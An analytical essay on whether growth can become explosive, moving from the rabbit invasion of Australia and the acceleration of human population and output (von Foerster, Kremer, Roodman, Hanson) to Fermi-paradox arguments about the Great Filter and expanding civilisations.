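Estimates of the peak rabbit population are much less certain. *The current status and future directions of myxoma virus* gives about three billion by 1930. That would be roughly four rabbits for every hectare of Australia, including the deserts, which seems high. But even a tenth of that would be a 12-million-fold increase on the original 24.

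The rabbit population grew fastest at the start. *Rooting Out Invasive Species* reports that the rabbits numbered in the millions within a decade. If that means two million, they doubled about every seven months. To reach three billion by 1930, they needed ten or eleven more doublings in about sixty years, or one about every six years.

A spreading species slows down in this way because it soon fills the land behind it and can grow only at the edge. The clearest data come from muskrats. Five escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and their descendants spread across Europe within three decades. The square root of the area they occupied rose at a constant rate. If density stays the same, the number of animals added each year is proportional to the square root of the population (k = 0.5 in the equation for self-reinforcing growth), so the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

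The percentage growth in a species' reach may slow even when its front speeds up. Australia's cane toads first spread at about 10 kilometres a year and later at about 50, as the fastest toads bred with one another at the front. A front that is 100 kilometres out and advances 10 kilometres a year extends its reach by 10% a year. At 2,000 kilometres out, advancing 50 kilometres a year extends it by only 2.5%.

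The rabbits had reached the west coast by 1906 and eventually ran out of suitable land. In December 1950 the myxoma virus, which scientists had brought in to control the rabbits, began spreading from trial sites in the Murray Valley. Earlier releases had failed in dry country without mosquitoes to carry the virus, as *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains. This time the virus killed more than 90% of the rabbits, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. Within two years, milder strains were appearing and the rabbits were evolving resistance.

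The government released a different virus in 1995 and another strain of it in 2017. *Rabbit hemorrhagic disease virus 2, 2010–2023* describes a related virus that appeared in 2015 without a deliberate release. Despite these viruses and a very severe population crash, Australia still had about 200 million wild rabbits in 2022, KVIA reported. That is eight million times the number that landed in 1859.

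The species as a whole has grown far less than the Australian colony. Australia has about thirteen times the area of Spain and Portugal, so if rabbits were equally dense in both places, the invasion would have made the species about fourteen times as numerous. The increase would be smaller if we also counted the rabbits already living elsewhere in Europe. Hanson wrote about species, so even this invasion falls well short of a thousandfold increase.

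### Why earlier rabbits failed

Five domestic rabbits arrived in Australia with the first British settlers in 1788, and historical records describe more than 90 importations to the mainland before Austin's. Some of these rabbits formed local populations, but none spread across the continent. After 90 importations without an invasion, Laplace's formula gives the next one about a 1% chance of starting an invasion. At least 30% of the earlier importations ended in releases into the wild. Counting only those releases, about 27 in all, raises the estimate to between 3% and 4%.

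Changes to the land may partly explain Austin's success. By 1859 farmers had opened up large pastures and were killing the predators that ate rabbits. But if that were the whole explanation, several of the existing populations should have started to spread at about the same time.

Alves and colleagues compared the DNA of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, Britain, France and domestic breeds. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single group that stretched across the continent. The group's genetic diversity fell with distance from Austin's estate, as expected if small numbers of rabbits repeatedly founded new colonies at the edge of the spread. Rabbits in this group most resembled wild rabbits from south-west England, where Austin's family had caught theirs. Of the other five, four from Sydney descended mainly from domestic stock, and one from a nearby national park descended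 from a separate British introduction.

Alves and colleagues conclude that wild ancestry made the difference. Domestic rabbits are tame and often brightly coloured, which makes them easy prey. Rabbits had also lived in Tasmania and New Zealand for decades without doing much harm, but their numbers grew rapidly in the 1860s after rabbits with wild ancestry arrived.

The DNA is strong evidence that one release produced nearly all of Australia's rabbits, but weaker evidence that wild genes were the reason. Whichever population first began growing quickly in newly suitable country might have filled it before the others could, even without a genetic advantage. The parallel with Tasmania and New Zealand makes that less likely, but the study included only seven rabbits from those two places, and farming was changing the land there too. Most likely, the invasion needed both wild rabbits and farmland.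 An expert in 1859 might have given Austin's rabbits better odds than 1%, but nobody seems to have seen the danger.

### Livestock, people and what the exceptions share

Farm animals have had the largest lasting increases of any big animals. The world has about 1.5 billion cattle, over a billion sheep, over a billion goats, nearly a billion pigs and more than 25 billion chickens. Geneticists have estimated that the cattle of Europe and the Near East descend from about eighty wild cows that people tamed around 10,500 years ago. Growth from eighty animals to 1.5 billion takes about 24 doublings, or one every 430 years or so. The true number of doublings is a little lower, because many cattle in South Asia and Africa descend from a separate domestication. On average, the growth was far too slow to look like a hockey stick to anyone alive at the time.

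Humans are the other clear exception. There are eight billion today, roughly 2,000 times as many as just before farming began. Unlike the Australian rabbits, they have multiplied a thousandfold as a whole species, and so have the animals they keep.

Most of these species had escaped something that had limited their numbers. Animals often leave their predators and diseases behind when they move, and *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) found more support for this idea than for the tens rule. The myxoma virus shows how much the absence of one disease can matter. Farmers free livestock from similar limits by killing wolves, treating infections and bringing food.

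A new habitat also matters, because a small group starts far below the habitat's carrying capacity. This happens only once in each place, which is why rabbits and foxes multiplied quickly and then stopped. Farming instead increased the number of people the same land could feed, and later improvements increased it again. Leafcutter ants and some termites also farm, but their methods improve only as fast as the insects evolve.

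## The accelerating growth of the human economy

The human economy is the one large exception Hanson concedes. World output has grown more than 40,000-fold since just before farming began, and growth sped up for most of that time. Researchers disagree about how. Some think the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of humanity, while others see a few long periods of steady growth, with sudden jumps in the rate between them. The two views lead to quite different forecasts.

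### Population and output since prehistory

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer compiled a population record that goes back a million years. Most of his early figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The growth rates below are averages from each date to the next one in his record, except for the last row, which brings the table closer to the present.

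| Year | World population | Yearly growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,400 years |
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 0.07% | 1,000 years |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 500 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 1,240 years |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 279 years |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
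| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 2020 | 7.8 billion | About 1% | About 70 years |

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, so population now takes roughly twice as long to double as it did in the 1960s. On these figures, population also grew more slowly for most of the first millennium AD than it had in the first millennium BC.

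In 2020 David Roodman did the same for world output in a post for Open Philanthropy. His series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 prices, which is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. It reaches $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Output doubled about once every 1,300 years before 1820, about once every 32 years between 1820 and 2000, and once more between 2000 and 2019. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output grew mostly because population did.

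### Friday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a paper in Science that gave a date for infinite population. Crowding slows most animal populations, but they reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at overcoming whatever limits it. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s:

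N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

Here N is the population and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a k of about 2 in the equation for self-reinforcing growth, so the percentage growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The formula eventually divides by zero, and the population doubles each time half of the time remaining until then passes. With a century left, the next doubling takes about 50 years and the one after it takes about 25.

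The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, which is impressive for a formula with three adjustable numbers. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, close to Kremer's figure, but it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

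The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

| Start of year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | About 4.1 billion |
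| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | About 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | About 7.8 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | About 8.3 billion |

The last population figure comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

For about three decades, the formula underestimated world population. Demographers had attacked it at once, pointing out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. One critic, Harold Dorn, predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). But in 1987 Umpleby published a piece titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is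 it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the forecast at the halfway point in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs interviewed, says the formula lost its accuracy around 1993.

The growth rate fell below the formula's much earlier, in about 1975. The formula requires growth of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is 1.9% a year in 1975 and 2.1% in 1980, while actual growth averaged 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. Population was so far above the curve by then that it stayed above it for almost twenty more years. Anyone who checked the forecast only against population totals would have thought it was doing well long after growth had stopped accelerating.

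The demographers were right that population could not keep following the formula. Even in countries with very high fertility, annual births are only about 5% of the population, and the formula requires growth above 5% from 2007 onwards. But growth stopped accelerating long before it reached that limit, because families began choosing to have fewer children. Assuming that growth would stay at its 1960s rate of 2% would have given about 11 billion people today, which is too high but far closer than the formula's prediction.

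Von Foerster probably wouldn't have been surprised. Time reported in 1960 that he didn't really believe the human population would become infinite. His paper ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a way for society to hold its population steady, and suggested an average family of just over two children. The world average is now roughly that, mostly without anybody imposing it. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, whose aim was partly to push people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did. Rocha also thinks the larger point was that people can't use past data to predict systems that regulate themselves.

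Rocha was answering the economist Javier Birchenall, who wrote in Science in October 2026 that the equation's failure is "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". That lesson is a little too simple. The curve was fitted to nearly two thousand years of data, a far longer record than most forecasters have, but without a reason to expect the link between more people and faster growth to hold in a rich world.

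### Why growth might rise with population

Kremer supplied a mechanism for the link, along with a reason for it to fail. He assumes that output depends on technology A and population p, while the amount of land is fixed:

Y = A·p<sup>α</sup>

Because α is less than 1, each extra person adds less output than the last, and income per person falls as population grows. When income is above subsistence, population rises until income falls back to subsistence, so population settles at the level the technology can support.

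Kremer then assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use what anyone invents. Twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, so technology grows at a rate g·p, where g is each person's research productivity. Since population follows technology,

(1/p)·dp/dt = (g/(1 − α))·p

The left side is the percentage growth rate of population, and it is proportional to population, as in von Foerster's formula.

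If this is right, dividing the growth rate by the population should always give about the same number. In Kremer's table, the result is about 0.6 percentage points per billion people in 1500, 1800 and 1960, even though population rose sevenfold over that period and war and plague sometimes stopped growth altogether. But the result is only 0.33 for AD 1, and it is 9.9 for 4000 BC. Early farming populations were growing about fifteen times as fast as the later pattern implies for their size, which looks more like a jump than a smooth curve.

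Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another, such as the Americas and Australia before Europeans arrived. Population and technology grew faster in the regions that started with more people. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the shape of one long curve. However, there were only a handful of such regions, and they differed in much besides population.

Kremer explains the recent slowdown by letting population lag behind technology in his model. Income then rises slowly above subsistence, and the loop weakens as richer families have fewer children. He already knew about the slowdown when he added this lag, so the model's fit to recent decades is not a successful prediction. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds that limits set by human biology might matter less if machines could do people's work.

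### Roodman's curve for output

Roodman studied output because he thought it reflected a society's ability to innovate better than population did. Output could also keep accelerating after population growth slowed. His curve through the data since 10,000 BC passes $500 trillion a year in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, then reaches infinity in 2047. Those figures imply a k of about 1.56, lower than for population but still well above 1.

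He then added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a run of inventions could change later growth. When he started 20 simulated histories in 10,000 BC, output became infinite before 3000 BC in one and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others. The range is much narrower when the simulations start from actual output in 2019. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

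That range covers the randomness of history and the uncertainty in fitting the model, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and simulating what should have come next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. If the model were right, the chance of that happening on any given three consecutive dates would be about one in a thousand. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been low compared with the simulations. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that the model can't fully account for the industrial revolution.

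The curve also overestimates current growth. It implies a rate of 1.79/(2047 − t), or almost 9% a year in 2026, when the world economy is growing by roughly 3%. A curve fitted a few years from now would therefore probably reach infinity later than 2047. Hanson's best hyperbolic fit to output, which used data up to 2000, reached infinity in 2004.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that an economy is unstable when its growth rate rises with its size, and that it could collapse as well as explode. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them, and output rises rapidly and then crashes.

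### Hanson's three periods

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) applies a stepped model of growth to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Hanson assumes that the economy usually grows at a constant percentage rate, but that very rarely a small sector that has been growing much faster becomes large enough to set the pace for the rest of the economy.

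He first added four exponential curves together. The sum fits with an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola. In the version he prefers, he combined three exponentials with a formula that lets the change from one to the next be abrupt or gradual:

C = (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

Here x is the output of the old way of growing and y that of the new. If a is 1, the two add up. If a is very large, the economy switches almost instantly to whichever is larger, and if a is close to zero, the change is very slow. The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which complemented each other. The fit's average error is 1.7%.

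| Period | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Speed-up over the period before | Growth in output it brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | About 150-fold | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250-fold | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140-fold | Over 590-fold so far |

The hunting period's speed-up is measured against the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size had doubled about every 34 million years.

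Hanson's models fit better than a hyperbola, but this is not decisive, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three. Hanson tested the forecasts himself, with mixed results. Using only data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicts a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, and the actual rise was 37-fold. The preferred version predicts only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it puts the switch to industry around 2060.

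Hanson forecasts the next period by assuming that its speed-up will resemble an earlier one. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, a change that first becomes noticeable in 2041 makes the economy grow more by 2047 than it had in the previous two million years.

The date is much less certain. If industry lasted as many doublings of output as farming or hunting, the next period should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts as many doublings as animal brains went through, the date is 2072. Counting only the doublings that happened while each period was dominant gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concluded that a dramatic change within a century was likely if the pattern held.

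These forecasts depend heavily on which of his models is used. The sum of four exponentials splits the rise of industry into two smaller steps, one starting in 1730 with a doubling time of 58 years and another in 1903 with a doubling time of 15 years. Under that model, the next doubling time could be from about 18 days to four years. Hanson (1998) had given a similar range of one month to four years in a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and said the change might come within about 50 years.

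Growth since 2000 has been slower than the preferred version predicts. That version places the world halfway through a slow change to output doubling every six years, so growth should still be rising. Its equation implies growth of about 5% a year in 2000 and 5.5% in 2020, but output grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The general idea of long periods of steady growth has held up better than Roodman's curve, since growth has neither soared nor collapsed.

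Hanson also suggests looking for signs of the next growth period in small sectors that already grow much faster than the economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. The whole economy later reached a similar speed, which weakly suggests that organised science was the small sector that took over. In 2000, his candidate for the next such sector was computer hardware, which was doubling every year or two. But he also notes that fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down as the size of the economy limits them, so finding one is only weak evidence that a new period is coming.

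### How much of the record is guesswork

"We haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky," McEvedy and Jones wrote of the early population figures in their atlas. "Well, not often." Their figures matter because later researchers kept reusing them. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for all his estimates before 1500. Kremer used it too. DeLong (1998) built his estimates of world output on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson built his on DeLong's. These series therefore often agree because they rely on the same guesses.

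The output figures are also partly circular. Maddison's estimates of world income per person started in 1820. For earlier dates, DeLong inferred income from how fast population was growing, assuming a straight-line relation between the two. Output and population therefore speed up together in these figures partly because of DeLong's assumption.

For the time before farming, which reading fits better depends almost entirely on the choice of population estimates. Kremer used estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. In these, the doubling time fell from 233,000 years to about 22,000 while everyone was still a hunter-gatherer, which fits the smooth reading. Hanson called Deevey's numbers speculation and replaced them with two estimates based largely on genetics: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. With four million people in 10,000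 BC, these give doubling times of about 220,000 and 250,000 years, a nearly steady rate that fits the stepped reading. Hanson's growth rate for nearly two million years of hunting therefore depends on three population estimates, and the geneticists whose work he used had said only that they couldn't rule out exponential growth.

Ben Garfinkel criticized the early data in a 2020 essay, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Some of the figures are invented, often with a theory of how populations grow already in mind, so fitting a growth model to them can simply recover that theory. He also showed that an error in one estimate could make a slowdown look like acceleration. On Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500. But if the true population in AD 1 was 1.5 times Kremer's estimate,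 the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and errors of that size are quite possible.

Archaeologists use radiocarbon dates as a rough guide to how many people lived in a region, and these dates often show isolated bursts of growth before AD 1. Such a burst can make an ordinary stretch of history look like the start of a new period, or hide the start of a real one. Garfinkel's objection removes most of the evidence that growth was already speeding up smoothly for thousands of years before the industrial revolution, but it doesn't cast doubt on the enormous speed-up around that time.

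In his reply, Roodman pointed out that a researcher can make any curve fit by calling every miss an error. He had modelled the shocks because a real test has to specify how large the errors are and how long their effects last. But he conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may teach us no more than careful argument.

Even good modern data don't determine when von Foerster's population curve reaches infinity. *End of the world in 2026?* refitted the curve with newer population figures and found that it still matches reasonably closely with the date moved to around 2100 and the exponent raised to 1.17.

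Some supporters of the stepped reading therefore rely less on the fitted curve than on other changes in society. Industry came with bigger cities, smaller families and new kinds of government, and farming changed societies just as thoroughly. These supporters attribute the gradual rise in world growth to countries industrialising at different times. Critics answer that parts of Europe had been getting richer for centuries before the industrial revolution, and that it had no single cause comparable to the planting of crops. The fifty-odd estimates of world output cannot settle the disagreement.

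### What three jumps can support

Only two of Hanson's three jumps are measured. The other, the jump to hunting, compares the growth of the human population with the growth of animal brains, and Hanson says that brain size doesn't translate directly into output. Leaving out the jump to hunting makes a surprisingly large difference.

Suppose that speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The standard formula for predicting one more case, applied to the three speed-ups in Hanson's table, gives a 95% range of a few days to about two months for the next doubling time. Only two of the three compare output with output, and using just those two widens the range to between about an hour and about ten years. Ten years is longer than the 6.3-year doubling time of Hanson's industrial period, so the wider range includes the possibility of no speed-up. His estimate of one to two weeks looks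 precise because the three speed-ups happened to be similar.

This calculation also assumes that another jump will come. Two jumps in one history can show that jumps are possible and that people living just before one had little reason to expect it, but we can't estimate a rate per century from them, because the gaps between them were so unequal and there is no second human history to compare. Industry has already brought more doublings of output than hunting or farming did. That could mean that the next jump is overdue, or that the number of doublings never affected the timing.

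### Where the jumps began

Hanson expected the next jump to be worldwide, provided that knowledge did not prove as hard to share as it was between humans and chimpanzees. In that oldest case, the gains stayed with a single species, while farming and industry spread much further.

The jumps in growth that came with farming and industry both began locally. People started farming independently in several regions, and farming populations grew for several thousand years before they were large enough to change the world total. Industry started in Britain and its near neighbours, then spread to the rest of Europe, the settler countries and Japan. The jumps look worldwide partly because the data are world totals, which don't show growth in individual regions.

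Japan began to industrialise roughly a century after Britain. Hanson's four-part model gives a doubling time of 58 years for that era, so a century was fewer than two doublings and a latecomer could still catch up. If output doubled every two weeks, a rival that started level but needed six months to copy the leader would fall thirteen doublings behind, and the leader's economy would be about 8,000 times as large. Hanson's forecast of a worldwide jump therefore requires knowledge to spread within weeks, far faster than farming or industry ever did.

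## Whether the silence of the universe shows that explosive growth is rare

Hanson's last premise looks beyond Earth. If civilisations often grew explosively, some would have spread across space where we could see them, and we see none, so such growth must be rare. The argument depends on three assumptions:

1. Many civilisations have reached roughly our level of technology.
2. A civilisation that grows explosively goes on to spread through space.
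3. We would notice if one had.

The silence of the universe is appealing as evidence because it covers so many stars, but nobody knows how many of them ever had a civilisation. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) counts about a billion trillion stars (10<sup>21</sup>) in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now.

### What astronomers could see

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation running on starlight must give off that energy as heat, which would show up as infrared light. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) looked for this heat in 129 nearby galaxies and found none. It concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain a civilisation using a quarter of the galaxy's starlight. The rule of three gives almost the same limit, 3/129 or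 2.3%.

Earlier searches covered more galaxies but were less sensitive. One examined about 100,000 galaxies but could have detected only civilisations that used at least half of their galaxy's light. In our galaxy, *Project Hephaistos* (2026) describes Webb telescope observations of two stars with suspicious infrared light that dust could explain.

A civilisation would have to use an enormous amount of energy for any of these searches to find it. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Milky Way gives off roughly 10<sup>37</sup> watts. In the most favourable galaxies, Curtis and colleagues could detect a civilisation using 4% to 5% of the starlight. Our energy use would have to double about 74 times to reach 4% of the Milky Way's light. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, so an economy of our size that grew a thousandfold in a year and then levelled off would be undetectable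 from another galaxy.

But slow growth would also become visible if it lasted. At 1% a year, 74 doublings take about 5,200 years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age, though spreading across the galaxy would take far longer. The silence is therefore evidence about growth that continues until it fills a galaxy, whether or not it was ever explosive.

### From growth to expansion

Hanson's 1998 paper argues that growth should lead to expansion because life on Earth has repeatedly filled new territory when it could. Only a few members of a civilisation need to leave. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) argues that one group launching a single self-replicating spacecraft is enough, so a civilisation stays at home only if everyone in it agrees to.

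Several papers reject this step. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that intelligent civilisations can't sustain exponential growth, which is close to what Hanson inferred in 2008. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes that technology has fairly ordinary limits, which could give civilisations less reason to explore. Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers small automated probes that our instruments would miss, though it treats the absence of old civilisations near us as a simpler explanation.

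An explanation of the silence based on what civilisations choose has to hold for almost all of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, note that even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain the silence. If there were ten billion civilisations, 100 million would be left. A physical limit is a more plausible explanation because it would apply to every civilisation without any need for them to agree. If travel between stars is impossible, explosive growth could be common on civilisations' home worlds without our ever knowing.

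Destruction by AI doesn't explain the silence well either. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) argues that an AI that wiped out its makers would go on to expand, and we would see that expansion. So if many civilisations have built such an AI, the silence is evidence that hard takeoffs are rare, whether they end well or badly for the makers.

### Where the improbable step lies

Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilisation. His 1998 paper lists nine steps in that process: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and colonisation. The silence implies that at least one step is extremely improbable, but it doesn't show which one, and his 2008 premise is true only if it is colonisation.

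Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence. One of his illustrations has eleven hurdles, nine of them biological, and on average one attempt in a hundred gets past each. Only one star in 10<sup>22</sup> passes them all, which is enough to explain why we see no other civilisations. If the hurdles were equally hard, a civilisation at our stage would still have a 1% chance of expanding across the universe, ten times the chance that his founders claimed for their venture.

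Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet cooled, but it could still be very improbable. Hanson illustrates this with a puzzle about locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Success is very unlikely, but in the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average, though one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, we can only look back from a planet where every step needed for our existence succeeded, so the time each step took is weak evidence of how hard it was.

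Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate how surprising an empty galaxy should be. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as how fast stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor.

A simplified example shows why using a single estimate for each factor is misleading. Suppose the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting all nine to the midpoint, 0.1, gives one civilisation per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors sometimes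 come out low together.

For the real factors, Sandberg and colleagues used ranges that reflect present knowledge. The widest by far was for the origin of life, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They centred it on one origin of life per suitable planet, which is generous. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but there was a 52% chance that we are alone in it. They then updated these results using different kinds of evidence.

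| Evidence included | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a large survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Taking the silence into account lowers the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, depending on the evidence, but lowers the estimate of how long civilisations last by about half at most. On these figures, the silence mainly suggests that life is rare and gives very little information about what civilisations do later.

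That result follows from the initial uncertainty about each factor. Nobody has measured the spread of 50 powers of ten; it is a judgement, much like Yudkowsky's choice of a logarithmic scale for time. But the conclusion doesn't need a spread that wide. Sandberg and colleagues say it would change if the uncertainty about the early steps shrank below about seven powers of ten, or if we were as unsure whether civilisations become detectable as we are about those steps. Biologists are nowhere near reducing the uncertainty about the early steps that far.

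### The rate per star and the rate per civilisation

The silence of the universe is evidence about how often a star gives rise to an expanding civilisation. A forecast about our own future depends instead on the share of technological civilisations that go on to explosive growth. That share can be close to one even if very few stars give rise to an expanding civilisation. The table below is based on 10<sup>21</sup> stars and the assumption that explosive growth always leads to visible expansion.

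| | Technological civilisations | Other civilisations expected | Share that grow explosively | Explosions expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare | One per 10<sup>23</sup> stars | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 |
| Explosive growth is rare | One per 10<sup>11</sup> stars | 10 billion | One in a trillion | 0.01 |
| Both are common | One per 10<sup>11</sup> stars | 10 billion | 90% | 9 billion |

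The silence rules out the bottom row. The other two rows each give a 99% chance of an empty sky, so we can't tell from the silence which is right. Yet our own growth will very probably become explosive if the first row is right, and almost certainly won't if the second is.

If we are very unsure how common civilisations are, the silence is only weak evidence that few of them expand. Suppose civilisations could be as common as one per 10<sup>10</sup> stars or as rare as one per 10<sup>50</sup>, with each power of ten equally likely. If all of them expand, the sky will be empty only if they are rarer than about one per 10<sup>21</sup> stars, and the probability of that is 29/40, or 72.5%. If only one in a thousand expands, they need only be rarer than about one per 10<sup>18</sup>, and the probability rises to 32/40, or 80%. An empty sky is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if one in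 a thousand expands as it is if they all do.

The evidence would be far stronger if we knew that civilisations were common. If there were one per 10<sup>18</sup> stars, there would be about a thousand. An empty sky would then be practically impossible if all of them expanded. If each had a one in a thousand chance of expanding, the chance of an empty sky would be 37%. This is why Hanson's 1998 paper describes a radio signal from another civilisation as bad news. A signal would mean that the early steps are easier than we thought, so more of the filter would have to lie ahead of us.

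### What observers can expect to see

Even a universe full of explosive growth might look empty to us. A civilisation that takes over a region presumably stops new ones from evolving there. Observers like us can therefore appear only where no one has arrived yet, and would see empty surroundings however crowded the universe was elsewhere. Survivorship bias in start-up data hides failures, but this effect would hide successes, because the observers who would have recorded them never exist.

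Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half of the universe by now if just one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Kipping concludes that we could exist in either a nearly empty universe or a nearly full one, because even a nearly full one has gaps. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) argues that living in such a gap would conflict with the usual assumption that our region of space is typical.

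The selection effect explains why no one is here, but we also see no one in distant galaxies. Whether we would see a civilisation depends on how fast it spreads. If one started a billion light years away, its light would reach us after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space, and we could watch it approach until it arrived. If it spread almost as fast as its own light, we would have hardly any time to see it. Olson calculates that the chance that we can see at least one such civilisation is 1 − v³/c³, where v is the speed of expansion and c is the speed of light.

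| Speed of expansion | Time between first light and arrival | Chance that at least one is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 9 billion years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 87.5% |
| 90% | 111 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% |

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) later built a full model on this effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They assume that intelligent life has to get through several very unlikely steps. If there are n steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T<sup>n</sup>. With their middle estimate of six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so most civilisations should appear far in the future, and humanity looks strangely early.

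They explain this by arguing that if fast-expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that evolves on its own has to do so before then. In their model, such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The economist who had cited the silence in 2008 as a sign that explosive growth is rare was now describing a universe where it is widespread.

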